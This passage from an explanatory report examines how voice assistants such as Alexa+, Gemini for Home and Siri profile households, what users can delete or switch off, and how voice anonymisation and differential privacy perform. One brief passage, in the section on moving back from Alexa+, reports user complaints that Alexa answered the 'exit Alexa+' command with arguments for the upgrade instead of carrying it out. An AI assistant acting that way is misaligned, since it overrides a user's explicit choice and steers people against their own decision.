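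### Why the disclosed labels are a lower bound

Both studies relied partly on what the companies chose to disclose, which may be less than they know. An advertising system can represent a customer as a vector, as speech software does with a voice, and use it to predict which advertisements they will click on without needing a readable label such as "likes Thai food". The individual numbers in the vector may not correspond to interests that the company could list.

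The Alexa study contains some evidence of such a gap. Six personas attracted significantly higher bids than the control, but Amazon disclosed interests for only one of them, the fashion persona. Something about the other five accounts had apparently made advertisers willing to pay more, and nothing in Amazon's replies accounted for it. When the researchers made their second request after using the skills, Amazon didn't return a file of advertising interests for four of the personas or for the control. The researchers asked again and still didn't receive the files.

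Part of this may have a less suspicious explanation. The bidders may have got information from somewhere other than Amazon, or the file may cover only one of Amazon's advertising products. Either way, an empty list of interests doesn't prove that a company has inferred nothing.

However, a company may not have learned every label it discloses from someone's voice commands. Google disclosed all 195 "homeowner" labels but had learned none of them that way. A list of labels can therefore include things the company has merely assumed, as well as leave out things it has inferred.

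A label doesn't show that anyone used it, and according to Northeastern University, it's unclear whether Google's labels affect which advertisements people see. The auction data come closer to showing a commercial effect because advertisers offered real money, but neither study includes a comparable auction test for Google Assistant or Siri.

### Advertising in Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

All these experiments predate Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, so they can't show how either assistant profiles people. In the tests, the older Alexa assigned no interests after general questions, but a language model could infer more from the same conversation. A system that can extract a taste for Thai food from a remark about noodles could presumably extract an interest for advertising too. Whether a company does this depends as much on its policies as on the technology.

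Amazon's policy does not rule out building advertising profiles from voice commands. Its FAQs, which cover Alexa+, define interest-based advertisements as ones based on a customer's "interactions with certain content or services", without excluding conversations. Amazon also gives skill developers and content providers, such as radio stations, an advertising ID, a code that lets them recognise a returning customer without knowing their name. The ID is different for each company and each device, which makes it harder for companies to combine their records. Customers can tell these companies not to use the ID for advertising profiles, but Amazon leaves it to the companies to comply.

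A company can also profit from knowing someone's tastes without showing them advertisements. Alexa+ has come with every compatible Fire TV device in the United States since August 2026, according to *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon says that viewers choose the assistant's top recommendation over 40% more often than they did with the old Alexa. Amazon didn't publish the starting figure, so this could be a rise from 10% to 14% or from 50% to 70%. If viewers increasingly take the first suggestion, being suggested first becomes more valuable to a film's maker. The figures don't show how far Amazon bases that suggestion on the viewer's profile, or whether anyone can pay for the position.

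Google may use the text of Google Assistant requests to personalise advertisements. However, in its privacy notice for the Gemini apps, last updated in October, Google (2026) states that Gemini chats "are not being used to show you ads" and promises to tell users clearly if this changes. This wording comes from a copy on ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of company policies.

Kenney (2026), in *Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More*, calls Google's claims "only half true", partly because Google uses Gemini data for many other purposes, including training its models. That may be a good reason to be careful with Gemini, but it isn't evidence that Google uses the chats for advertising. Kenney also points to reported plans to put advertisements in Gemini. Those advertisements wouldn't necessarily break Google's promise either, because Google could show a restaurant advertisement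 next to a question about restaurants without using anything the person had said before.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the promise covers Gemini for Home. The promise appears in the notice for the Gemini apps, but Gemini for Home keeps its own activity log, Home History. By default, Google deletes entries in that log after 18 months. If Google decided to use them for advertising, it could in principle start with more than a year of a household's requests.

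### Meta's use of conversations for advertising

Meta was more explicit when it announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. The policy covers both spoken and typed conversations, and Meta AI also runs on the company's smart glasses. In Meta's example, someone who chats with the assistant about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. The policy didn't initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

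Meta's own announcement describes this passive personalisation, so no experiment with invented customers is needed to show that it exists. Meta said it would not use conversations about certain sensitive topics, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, to show people advertisements, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement how well it keeps to these limits. Its software has to identify a conversation as being about health before it can exclude it. That is easy if someone asks about chemotherapy, but harder if they ask which hiking trails are gentle enough for a person with a bad knee.

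## What users can see, delete and switch off

Amazon, Google and Apple all let people view and delete at least some of their past requests. Their privacy pages don't describe a complete list of what each company has inferred from those requests. Users therefore have more control over their stored requests than over the preferences an assistant infers from them.

### Amazon's controls

Most of Alexa's privacy settings are in its app, under More and then Alexa Privacy. Echo users can also ask "What are my privacy settings?", according to Amazon's *Change Your Alexa Privacy Settings*. The table summarises the controls Amazon describes.

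| Record or use | Can the user see it? | Can the user delete it? | Can the user stop it? | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Yes | Yes | Amazon can delete it after processing, but the Echo still sends it | Voice ID |
| Transcripts | Yes | Yes | No, the shortest automatic limit is 30 days | Some personalisation |
| Voiceprint (voice ID) | Amazon describes no way to inspect it | Yes | Yes, by not creating one | Recognising the speaker |
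| Remembered preferences | Partly, through shopping details and saved notes | Partly, through shopping details | Amazon's FAQs describe no general switch | Amazon doesn't say |
| Smart-home history | Last 30 days, or more on request | Yes, though summaries may remain | By disconnecting the device | Hunches and suggested routines may get worse |
| Advertising interests | On request, but possibly incomplete | Yes, on Amazon's UK site | Partly, with separate settings for Amazon and other companies | Advertisements become less relevant |
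| Human review | No | Only the customer's own copy of the recording | A setting covers voice recordings | Amazon lists nothing |
| Model training | No | No, Amazon may keep trained systems | The same setting covers voice recordings | Amazon lists nothing |

Amazon's setting for human review and training lets customers manage how the company uses their voice recordings to improve its services and develop new features. Amazon doesn't mention transcripts or typed requests when it describes the setting, so someone who opts out may still contribute text to training.

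### What deletion leaves behind

When a customer deletes a chat, Amazon removes its recordings and text from the cloud but may keep other records of the conversation, such as products the customer searched for, actions Alexa took and preferences Alexa has stored. Keeping some of these makes sense, since someone who deletes the request "remind me at six" probably still wants the reminder. But Amazon may also keep a record of Ruth's taste for Thai food, which she never asked Alexa to store.

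When a user deletes a file they shared with Alexa+, Amazon may keep text from it, descriptions of its pictures or a summary. If Ruth deletes a recipe, for example, Amazon may still have its text, which is most of what the file contained.

Deletion also takes time, and Amazon doesn't give a fixed period for it. Until the data is deleted, Alexa may still use it to personalise answers, and Amazon may still include it in a reply to a data access request. If Alexa suggests a Thai restaurant the day after Ruth deletes her remark, this doesn't show that the deletion failed.

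Deletion may not remove copies that Amazon has separated from the customer's identity, or data stored on the Echo itself. It doesn't remove data that a skill's developer has kept. Deleting a recording also doesn't undo its use in training, and Amazon may continue to use systems it has trained on the data.

If a customer clicks the thumbs-down icon or says "Alexa, I have feedback", Amazon keeps a copy of the related text even if the customer deletes the chat. So if someone reports an embarrassing false activation, Amazon may keep a transcript that they can no longer delete from their history.

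Deleting location data requires a separate request. According to Amazon's *Learn How We Use Alexa Geolocation Data And How To Delete It*, that request doesn't delete location-based routines and reminders, or the answers Alexa gave using location data. Customers have to delete those elsewhere.

When a customer chooses "Don't save recordings", the strictest setting for audio, Amazon also deletes all earlier recordings and every voice ID on the account. Milder settings can also affect voice IDs. If Ruth chooses automatic deletion after three months, Amazon may eventually delete the recordings behind her voice ID, and Alexa may stop recognising her. She may not connect this with a setting she changed months earlier.

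Deleting recordings used to be easier because customers could do it by voice. In an older post, Amazon promoted commands such as "Alexa, delete what I just said" and reported that customers had used them millions of times. Alexa+ doesn't accept these commands, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, so customers have to use the app or website. This is a particular loss for guests. If Ruth had enabled spoken deletion on the original Alexa, Colin could presumably have used it after saying something he regretted. With Alexa+, he has to ask Ruth or Daniel to delete the recording.

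### The setting Amazon withdrew in March 2025

Until 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could keep their recordings on the device by choosing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". Two weeks earlier, Amazon emailed people who used the setting to say it was ending, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. Amazon said it was removing the setting because its new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud.

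The remaining alternative was "Don't save recordings". The Echo used to process these customers' audio itself, but now Amazon receives it and customers have to trust the company to delete the recording afterwards. They also lose features that depend on voice ID, such as personal calendar events.

Reid reports in *Amazon quietly disables two key privacy features in its Alexa speakers* that only about 0.03% of Echo users, or three in every 10,000, had the old setting on. Amazon defended the change by saying it was concentrating on the privacy tools customers used most.

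The figure understates interest in the setting, since only some high-end models offered it and customers had to turn it on themselves. But limited availability can't fully explain the low uptake, because even if only one user in ten had a suitable Echo, just 0.3% of those users would have turned the setting on.

Most Echos were already sending recordings to Amazon, so the change removed a protection that most owners weren't using, though Popular Science describes it as affecting all of them. The few who were using the protection were probably among the customers who cared most about it. Reid suggests Home Assistant Voice Preview as an alternative that can process speech on the device, but notes that it does less than Alexa and suits people with technical skills.

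### Moving to Alexa+ and back

When Amazon began moving Prime members to Alexa+ automatically in January 2026, some found out only because Alexa sounded or behaved differently. TechRepublic reports that Reddit users objected mainly to not being given a choice beforehand, rather than to the price or the new features.

In its notification, Amazon tells these customers to say "Alexa, exit Alexa+" if they want the original assistant back. Some Reddit users reported that this didn't work, even after several attempts. A few said Alexa responded with arguments for the upgrade instead of carrying out the command. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the command fails.

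Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* gives a different command, "End Alexa+". Prime members can also leave through the Alexa+ website. Other household members can leave without ending the main account holder's subscription. Anyone who leaves has to turn off Follow Up Mode separately.

Customers who leave Alexa+ still can't deactivate the free, limited version in the app and on Alexa.com. Amazon directs them to the Alexa Privacy page to manage their Alexa+ data, which suggests that cancelling doesn't delete it.

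### Advertising settings

Alexa has separate settings for advertisements from Amazon and from other companies. A switch under Manage Your Alexa Data stops Amazon from personalising advertisements on Alexa, but not on Amazon Music or Fire TV, even when someone uses Alexa to control them. The setting for other companies is under Manage Skill Permissions and Ad Preferences. After a customer opts out, those companies still receive an advertising ID for purposes such as detecting fraud and limiting how often an advertisement repeats, but the customer can reset the ID.

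Neither setting removes the advertisements. On an Echo Show, a customer can swipe past an advertisement or hide it for 30 days, but can't turn advertisements off altogether, according to Amazon's *Manage Ads and Other Suggested Content on Your Echo Devices*. Personalised recommendations also continue, so Ruth may still get suggestions for noodles.

On its UK site, Amazon lets customers opt out of personalised advertisements and, as a separate choice, delete personal information from its advertising systems (*Interest-Based Ads*). Someone who objects to the profile itself would need to do both, but the published test of Alexa's opt-out doesn't show whether doing both would remove interests inferred from voice requests.

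### Google's controls

Google puts most of the controls for Gemini for Home in Home History. Users can delete a single request, a day, a chosen period or everything. They can also change the automatic deletion period from 18 months to 3 or 36, or have Google keep the log until they delete it. In the table, "not covered" means Google's help page on Home History doesn't deal with that record or use.

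| Record or use | Can the user see it? | Can the user delete it? | Can the user stop it? | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and transcripts (Google lists only "activity") | Yes | Yes | Yes, by turning off Home History | Google lists nothing |
| Voiceprint, remembered preferences, smart-home history | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Advertising interests | Some, in My Ad Center | Not covered | Google offers tools to limit profiling | Not covered |
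| Human review | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Model training | No | Not covered | Apparently, by turning off Home History | Google lists nothing |

While Home History is on, Google uses the logged activity to improve its services, including by training generative AI models. The help page describes no way to keep the log but opt out of training. Amazon has a separate setting for this, at least for recordings. To remove earlier requests when turning Home History off, users have to choose "Turn off and delete activity", because "Turn off" keeps them.

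Human review can limit what users can delete from the Gemini app. When users turn off activity saving, Google still uses their chats to respond and to protect people, sometimes with help from human reviewers (Google, 2026). If a reviewer has seen a chat, Google may keep it for up to three years after the user deletes it, according to SlashGear's *4 Of The Most Concerning Things In Google's Gemini AI Privacy Policy*. These rules cover the app, and Google may treat requests to home speakers differently.

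### Apple's controls

Apple keeps much of Siri's history on the user's device and doesn't link the data it receives to an Apple Account. The table is based on Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, last updated in October 2026, and related pages.

| Record or use | Can the user see it? | Can the user delete it? | Can the user stop it? | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Apple stores none by default | Apple describes no way to delete recordings users agreed to share | Yes, by not opting in | Apple lists nothing |
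| Transcripts | Siri AI chats, in the Siri app | Siri AI chats individually or in bulk, others by turning off Siri | By turning off Siri; a separate setting covers searches | Siri |
| Voiceprint | Apple describes no way to inspect it | Apple describes no separate deletion | By not setting up voice recognition | Recognising the speaker |
| Remembered preferences | Personalised features and apps, but not inferences | Partly, by turning off Siri | Yes, for suggestions and individual apps | Those suggestions |
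| Smart-home history | Apple mentions device names, but no history | – | – | – |
| Advertising interests | Apple says it builds no marketing profile from Siri data | – | – | – |
| Human review | No | Apple may keep reviewed samples beyond two years | Yes, by not opting in | Apple lists nothing |
| Model training | No | Apple describes no way | Partly | Apple lists nothing |

Apple stores information about each request, such as its category and whether Siri completed it, for up to two years. It links this information to a random identifier that changes several times an hour. The changing identifier makes it hard for Apple to build a long-term profile of Ruth from the data, but also for Ruth to find her records or ask Apple to delete them.

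Users have to opt in before Apple stores their audio or lets people review it. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, only its own employees can listen to the recordings. But opting out doesn't end all storage or training. Apple may use the two-year request data to fine-tune its models, and by default it also stores searches made through Siri, such as requests for an album or a fact. Users can stop this storage by turning off Help Apple Improve Search, but according to Apple's *Search & Privacy*, searches are still stored for anyone who has opted in to improving Siri. *5 Essential Siri AI Privacy Settings You Need To Change* (Adorno, 2026) is therefore too generous in stating that Apple isn't collecting data without consent, unless using Siri counts as consent.

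Siri AI, the new version in beta, keeps more of the conversation where users can find it. *Apple Keeps Your Siri AI Conversations* (Adorno, 2026) explains that users can delete chats one at a time or several at once. Apple encrypts the history when syncing it between a user's devices, so Apple can't read it. Siri AI isn't available on iPhones or iPads in the European Union, but it is available there on Macs and Apple's Vision headsets (Apple, 2026).

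The new Siri also has deeper access to what is on the phone. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, notes that Apple has combined it with the phone's search, so someone who pulls down the screen to find an app now also invokes Siri. Users can stop Siri from drawing on an app's information by adding that app to an Excluded Apps list. Deleting other Siri transcripts is less convenient because users have to turn Siri off, and Apple isn't clear about whether that is enough. It says in one place that turning off Siri deletes the transcripts, and in another that turning off both Siri and Dictation does.

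### Pages that show part of the profile

Amazon's About You page lets customers view, edit and remove details that affect their shopping recommendations. They can also ask Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store, "What do you know about me?"

What people say to Alexa can affect this shopping profile. In Amazon's example, someone tells Alexa on an Echo Show that their sourdough starter needs feeding every 12 hours, and Alexa for Shopping can then suggest flour. About You may show some information from conversations with Alexa, but Amazon describes it as a page about shopping, not a list of everything Alexa+ stores. Ruth's taste for Thai food might appear there because it affects groceries, but it might not.

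Removing a detail from About You may not delete it. Amazon says customers can remove information they don't want it to use for personalisation, but that doesn't rule out keeping the information for other purposes. Asking Alexa what it knows is convenient, but the answer is likely to be a summary, and customers can't tell what it omits.

The notes in Remember This are easier to check, because customers asked Alexa to store them. Amazon's *Manage Remember This with Alexa+* explains how to view and archive notes, but not how to delete them. BGR describes a privacy dashboard where customers can view and delete "things it's learned about you", but Amazon's FAQs describe separate pages for history, notes and attachments, and don't mention a full list of inferred preferences.

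A fuller list is technically possible. When ChatGPT users requested their data for the memory audit, the files included stored memories as readable sentences. If Alexa+ also stores preferences as text, Amazon could show Ruth "The user likes Thai food".

### Finding out why an answer was personalised

Alexa users can ask "Why did you do that?" after something unexpected happens. According to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Tell You Why Something Just Happened*, Alexa briefly explains recent voice requests, Bluetooth connections, routines and other events. In Pocket-lint's example, music starts playing and Alexa explains that someone in another room has connected by Bluetooth. This explanation is useful, but it concerns a recent event rather than a preference from six weeks ago. Daniel could ask why he got so many Thai restaurants, but Amazon doesn't say that Alexa would mention Ruth's remark.

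Apple users can turn on a report that lists the requests their device has sent to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for harder tasks, and export it as a file. Apple designed the report to show how it processes people's data, but it doesn't explain why Siri gave a particular answer.

A company could explain more if its assistant retrieves stored facts and adds them to the prompt. It could show Daniel which facts the model received, with the date and the speaker's name. Even then, he wouldn't know whether the fact about Thai food had changed the answer, because there might be many good Thai restaurants nearby. The system could test this by answering his question several times with that fact and several times without it, since language models can give different answers to the same question. If four of the five suggestions were typically Thai with the fact and only one without it, the stored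 preference would probably be responsible.

The comparison would take more work than asking the model for a reason, but it would be better evidence, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

### Whether the menus mislead people

Designers and regulators use the terms "deceptive design" and "dark patterns" for menus that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The automatic move to Alexa+ arguably fits this description, because Amazon made the new assistant the default and users who disliked it had to find out how to leave. Alexa has also reportedly given responses defending the upgrade, which would be a more serious example if they were common.

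Some of the wording could also mislead people without being false. Amazon warns that deleting recordings "could degrade your experience". This is true for someone who loses a voice ID, but the same warning covers deleting one request about the weather. With "Don't save recordings" selected, transcripts still remain for 30 days, although the name suggests that nothing is kept. The name of Apple's "Help Apple Improve Search" setting mentions the benefit to Apple but not that Apple stores people's searches.

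Some of this has innocent explanations. Alexa's advertising menus are separate partly because they apply to different companies, and a label can't list every exception. Amazon also explains the exceptions in its FAQs and lets customers reach their privacy settings by voice.

Complaints and awkward labels don't show how many people misunderstand the controls. To measure this, researchers could ask people to stop Alexa from using their taste in food, then record which settings they chose and whether they thought they had succeeded. Many would probably delete their voice history and believe that was enough.

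### Removing the Thai food preference

Suppose Ruth works out why Daniel got the list of Thai restaurants and wants to stop it happening again. Deleting her remark from Alexa's history may not be enough, because Amazon may keep the preference. If the preference appears in About You, she may be able to remove it from her shopping profile there, but Amazon doesn't say whether this would affect restaurant suggestions. Turning off interest-based ads wouldn't affect those suggestions. Going back to the original Alexa might not help either, because Amazon doesn't limit its Thai-food example to Alexa+.

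Choosing not to save recordings could make Ruth's tastes affect Daniel more, because without voice IDs Alexa would be less able to separate their preferences. If they want to prevent this, it may work better for both of them to create voice IDs and let Amazon keep the recordings.

Ruth could also tell Alexa to stop suggesting Thai food. Amazon's "Hello" example suggests one correction may be enough, but it would replace the stored preference with a wrong one, because Ruth does like Thai food. She could instead say that the preference is hers and not Daniel's, but Amazon doesn't explain whether Alexa can store that distinction.

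With a Google speaker, Ruth could turn off Home History and delete her remark, but Google's help page doesn't explain what happens to a preference Gemini has already taken from it. If she had made the remark to Siri on her own iPhone, the history would be stored on her devices, and Daniel could ask his own phone for a restaurant without Siri drawing on what Ruth had said to hers.

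## Masking speech, faces and habits before they are stored

Ruth can delete a recording only after Amazon has it. Masking methods alter or discard the sensitive part of the data before the company stores it. Voice anonymisation hides who spoke, mood filters hide the tone, body outlines hide faces, and differential privacy hides one household's habits among those of many. None of these hides the sentence "I like Thai food", which is enough for Alexa to change Daniel's restaurant suggestions. To keep that sentence from Amazon, the family would need an assistant that processes speech at home. Some forms of local processing are already on sale, but voice anonymisation and mood filters for home assistants are still mostly research.

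### Replacing the speaker's voice

Voice anonymisation alters speech in a way that keeps the words but makes the speaker hard to identify. A typical system first separates a recording into numbers representing the content (roughly, the sounds that make up the words), the pitch, and a vector representing the speaker's voice, much like a voiceprint. It then replaces the speaker's vector with that of a "pseudo-speaker", who may not be a real person. Finally, a synthesiser combines the original content with the new voice.

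*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to mask a speaker's voice. One older system finds the 200 voices in a collection that least resemble the speaker's, picks 100 at random and averages them. Another generates an artificial voice and multiplies the pitch and loudness of each speech sound by random numbers between 0.6 and 1.4, because intonation can also identify people. The most drastic method turns the speech into text and generates new speech from the text alone.

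The first step is the difficult one because no system perfectly separates what is said from who is saying it. How long Ruth holds a vowel, for example, depends partly on the word and partly on her habits.

### Why the attacker's knowledge matters

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition that began in 2020, scores these systems on privacy and usefulness. It measures privacy by the equal error rate of a speaker recogniser that tries to identify people from their anonymised speech. A higher rate means better privacy, and at 50% the recogniser does no better than chance.

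The main measure of usefulness is the word error rate, the number of mistakes a speech recogniser makes for each word spoken:

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words spoken

If Ruth says "turn on the kitchen light" and the software transcribes this as "turn on the chicken light", one of the five words is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%.

The privacy score depends heavily on the attacker. Suppose someone has old recordings of Ruth and wants to know whether an anonymised clip is hers. An attacker who doesn't know about the anonymisation compares her real voice with a disguised one and finds little resemblance. An attacker with the same anonymisation software can disguise the old recordings too, then compare the two disguised voices. A stronger attacker also trains the speaker-recognition model on thousands of anonymised clips from known speakers, so that it can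 identify people from whatever traces of their real voices remain.

In *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021), attackers had error rates above 50% against several anonymisation systems, but only when they didn't know the speech had been anonymised. This is little reassurance if the attacker is the company that runs the assistant, since it would know exactly how its own anonymiser worked.

In *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues tested how well two similar systems hide a speaker's identity in French, Spanish, English and German. Both rebuild speech from a transcript, but one reuses the speaker's timing and an altered version of their pitch and loudness, while the other generates all three from the text. The average equal error rate, which is higher when speakers are harder to identify, was 11.8% for the first and 40.5% for the second, so much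 of what identified speakers was their delivery. The second system was still far from usable, because a speech recogniser got 22% of its words wrong on average, and 31% in German.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Thirteen teams entered 36 systems in the 2024 challenge, which used English speech and the strongest of the three attackers. The table shows some of the best results. The last column is the average share of clips in which software picked the right emotion from four options, so guessing would give 25%.

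| Method | Equal error rate | Word error rate | Emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Blend of other speakers' voices, keeping emotion | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Speech compressed into codes, with a new speaker | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| Random choice between voice conversion and rebuilding from text | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Rebuilding from text only | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

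Only six of the 36 systems reached 40%. One of the six, the system that compresses speech into codes, didn't fully follow the rules for preparing the attacker's training data, so its result may overstate its privacy.

The organisers then invited other teams to attack four of the best entries and three of their own systems. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attackers cut the equal error rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, although the best anonymisers stayed above 25%. The conclusions of the organisers' later paper mention rates below 20%, but this conflicts with the paper's discussion of the attacks. No team attacked the system that rebuilds speech from text only, so its 49.5% rate is untested against these stronger methods.

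An equal error rate of 25% is weaker protection in a home than it sounds, because the attacker has so few people to choose from. Suppose a request is equally likely to come from Ruth, Daniel, Ivy or Colin, and the recogniser matches it to Ruth. The probability that she made it is:

0.75 / (0.75 + 3 × 0.25) = 50%

If the recogniser matches three requests from the same speaker to Ruth, and its mistakes are independent, the probability that the speaker is Ruth rises to 90%. Its mistakes probably aren't independent, so this overstates the effect of repetition, but a few requests could still be enough to pick out one member of a family.

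The 2026 challenge uses a stronger attacker, which its organisers first trained on about 9,000 hours of converted voices. The score of their best English baseline from 2024 fell from 34% to 21.3%. Some of that drop may be because the new test also compares men's voices with women's, which are easier to tell apart. A much simpler method, which only shifts the resonances of the voice, scored 4.7%, compared with 3.9% for unaltered speech, so it gave almost no protection. It also raised the word error rate from under 2% to about 10%.

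For the same reason, *LiveAnon* (2026), a study of anonymising speech as it streams, reports its results under the 2024 and 2026 attackers separately. Streaming matters for a voice assistant because disguising a whole sentence before starting on the answer would keep people waiting. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (2025) tested five systems that had to work in real time, and every one leaked some identity. The best system hid identity almost perfectly. With the weakest, the real speaker was among the attacker's 50 most likely candidates 45% of the time.

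Average scores can also hide how little protection some people get. One system in the 2024 challenge protected men less than women, with an equal error rate of 20% for men and 34% for women. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) instead measures how much an attacker learns from the real speaker's place in a ranking of voices by similarity, including in the worst cases. It found leaks in the 2024 systems that the equal error rate had missed.

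A mathematical guarantee would reduce this dependence on the latest attacker. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) adds random noise to its representation of speech in a way that provably limits what the representation reveals about the speaker. It kept the word error rate below 4% and reached an equal error rate of 41.2%, though that was against the 2024 attacker. The proof should hold against stronger attackers too, but only for the information it covers. It doesn't cover the words spoken, so Ruth could still identify herself by saying her name.

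### What anonymisation would do in a kitchen

Even disguising Ruth's voice perfectly wouldn't make her anonymous to Amazon, because her request comes from her Echo and Amazon files it under her account. Tomashenko and colleagues point out that names, locations and patterns of use can identify someone even when their voice doesn't. In a home, anonymisation would mainly hide which member of the family spoke. It would also help if recordings leaked or a reviewer knew the speaker.

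Disguising the speaker's voice would prevent Alexa from using voice IDs, making it more likely to apply Ruth's tastes to Daniel. The Echo in Ruth's kitchen could recognise her first, then disguise her voice and attach a label such as "speaker 2" to the request. This would keep her preferences separate from Daniel's, but Amazon could again build a profile of one person.

The challenge results may also overstate how well anonymisation would work in a kitchen. The privacy tests and word error rates come from clean recordings of adults reading audiobooks aloud, one speaker at a time. Tomashenko and colleagues cite work in which anonymisation distorted the words in noisy, spontaneous speech. If Ivy talks over her mother while the extractor fan is on, the assistant may misunderstand more of the request.

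No major home assistant is known to anonymise voices before storing them. Ruth can't easily add an anonymiser to an Echo herself, because the software would have to run between the microphone and Amazon's servers.

### Hiding the mood

A company could receive an anonymised recording of Ruth and still label it "sad". The 2024 challenge required systems to preserve emotion, partly because call centres might want to analyse how customers feel without knowing who they are. The system that compresses speech into codes hid identity fairly well, but the emotion recogniser still scored 61% on its output, compared with 71% on the original speech.

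In *Emotionless* (2019), Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle proposed a mood filter for voice assistants. The software sits between the user and the cloud, and converts speech into a version with fewer signs of emotion before passing it on. They reported that it reduced emotion recognition by about 96%. Later research has moved towards letting users control several traits separately, so that someone could hide their identity, mood and age, or only one of them.

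Rebuilding speech from text also masks the speaker's mood, although the method wasn't designed to. Emotion recognition fell to 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, because the speaker's tone never reaches the synthesiser. A system that used the original pitch to try to restore some emotion did no better, at 29.4%.

These scores may overstate how well anonymisation hides mood. The challenge trained its emotion recogniser only on ordinary speech, so the recogniser is comparable to the weaker attackers in the identity tests. A company that wanted to detect people's moods could train its software on anonymised recordings. Such training would help less with speech rebuilt from text, which keeps only the words, though words like "I'm fed up with this" still reveal a mood.

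A filter can also make a speaker seem to be in a different mood. With several systems that rebuild speech, the recogniser detected almost no sadness, and with some others it correctly labelled 80–94% of happy clips but only 29–45% of sad ones. If Ruth asks for her usual groceries in a sad voice and the filter makes her sound cheerful, a company that labels moods will store a false one, which may be no better for her than the true one.

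Flattening the tone also removes information an assistant could use to answer. "Great, another Thai restaurant" is a compliment or a complaint depending on how Daniel says it. An assistant that receives a flat version might store the opposite of what he meant.

### Outlines and labels in place of video

A device with a camera can keep the images and send only the data the assistant needs, such as the positions of points on a person's body. Software finds the shoulders, elbows, knees and other points in each frame and sends their coordinates. A common format uses 17 points, so each frame becomes 34 numbers. A company that received these numbers could tell that someone had raised a hand or fallen over, but couldn't see their face, their clothes or the letters on the table behind them.

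An outline can still identify people because it shows their proportions and how they walk. In a family of four, height may be enough to tell Ivy from her parents. A sequence of outlines also shows when people eat, how long they sit still and whether someone has started to limp.

An event label, such as "palm raised" or "person entered", reveals much less. Amazon's Gestures and presence detection features already work much like this.

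Labels mask what is in a video only if they replace the video. Google keeps the footage when it adds written descriptions to camera clips, and the descriptions make that footage easier to search.

If a device keeps only a label, nobody can check later whether the label was right. For example, if a camera records "person fell" when someone was only lying on the floor to look for a screw, there is no picture to show the mistake. The device can also label only the events its designers thought of in advance.

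Local gesture recognition is therefore in real products, but outlines remain mainly a research method for home assistants.

### Learning habits from many homes

Companies often want to know what people do in general, such as when most households turn off their porch lights. Federated learning and differential privacy are two ways to learn this without collecting everyone's history in readable form.

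In federated learning, the company sends each device a copy of a shared model. The device trains its copy on the household's data and returns only the changes to the model's numbers, which a server averages. If devices in three homes return changes of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5 to one number, the server changes it by +0.2 and sends out the new version. A prediction feature such as Hunches could in principle learn this way, so the times when Ruth locks her door would stay in the house.

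The changes can leak information because they depend on the data. If only one household uses an unusual word, a change connected with that word may reveal that someone there said it. Designers can reduce this risk by letting the server see only the total of the changes from many homes, or by adding noise.

Differential privacy puts a limit on such leaks. Take two sets of data, D and D′, that are identical except for one household's records. A method M is differentially private if, for any possible result r,

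P(M(D) = r) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) = r)

The designers choose ε (epsilon), and e is about 2.718. If ε is 0, the household's data has no effect on the result. If ε is 1, including the household can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε means more privacy but also more noise.

Suppose a company wants to know how many households like Thai food. Each speaker sends the true answer with probability 75% and the opposite answer otherwise. A household that likes Thai food is then three times as likely to send "yes" as one that doesn't, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

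If 30% of 10,000 households like Thai food, the company should receive about 40% "yes" answers:

0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.40

It knows how often the speakers lie, so it can work backwards to the true share:

(0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.30

With this many households, the estimate would usually be within two percentage points of the true figure. But the company learns much less about Ruth. If her speaker sends "yes", the probability that her household likes Thai food rises only from 30% to 56%.

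The protection weakens if the company repeats the same question. If Ruth's speaker answers it ten times, with a new random choice each time, the values of ε add up to about 11. Ten "yes" answers would leave almost no doubt that the true answer is "yes". A small ε for each day can therefore add up to a large one over a year.

Neither method would have stopped Daniel's list of Thai restaurants. Differential privacy ensures that a result is nearly the same whether or not Ruth's data is included, but passive personalisation is useful only if her data changes the result. If Alexa chose restaurants using the noisy answers, it would have the wrong preference for one household in four. To avoid this, the assistant needs an accurate record of Ruth's taste. A company can therefore protect her in its national statistics and still keep "The user likes Thai food" in her profile.

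Both methods are in use, mostly for features that many people share. Apple has used differential privacy to collect statistics such as the popularity of emoji, and Google has used federated learning to improve word predictions on its phone keyboard.

A device can hide individual habits from a company by learning them locally and not sending them. Apple says its Siri Suggestions feature learns how people use their devices and apps this way. This is still passive personalisation, but the device can learn its owner's habits accurately without Apple having to know them. The approach works less well for a shared kitchen speaker, which could keep all its records at home and still confuse one person's habits with another's.

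### Processing requests at home

Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition, on sale since December 2024, is a speaker for people who run the open-source Home Assistant software on a computer at home. The speaker detects the wake word itself and passes the request to that computer, which can turn it into text, work out the command and switch on a light without using the internet.

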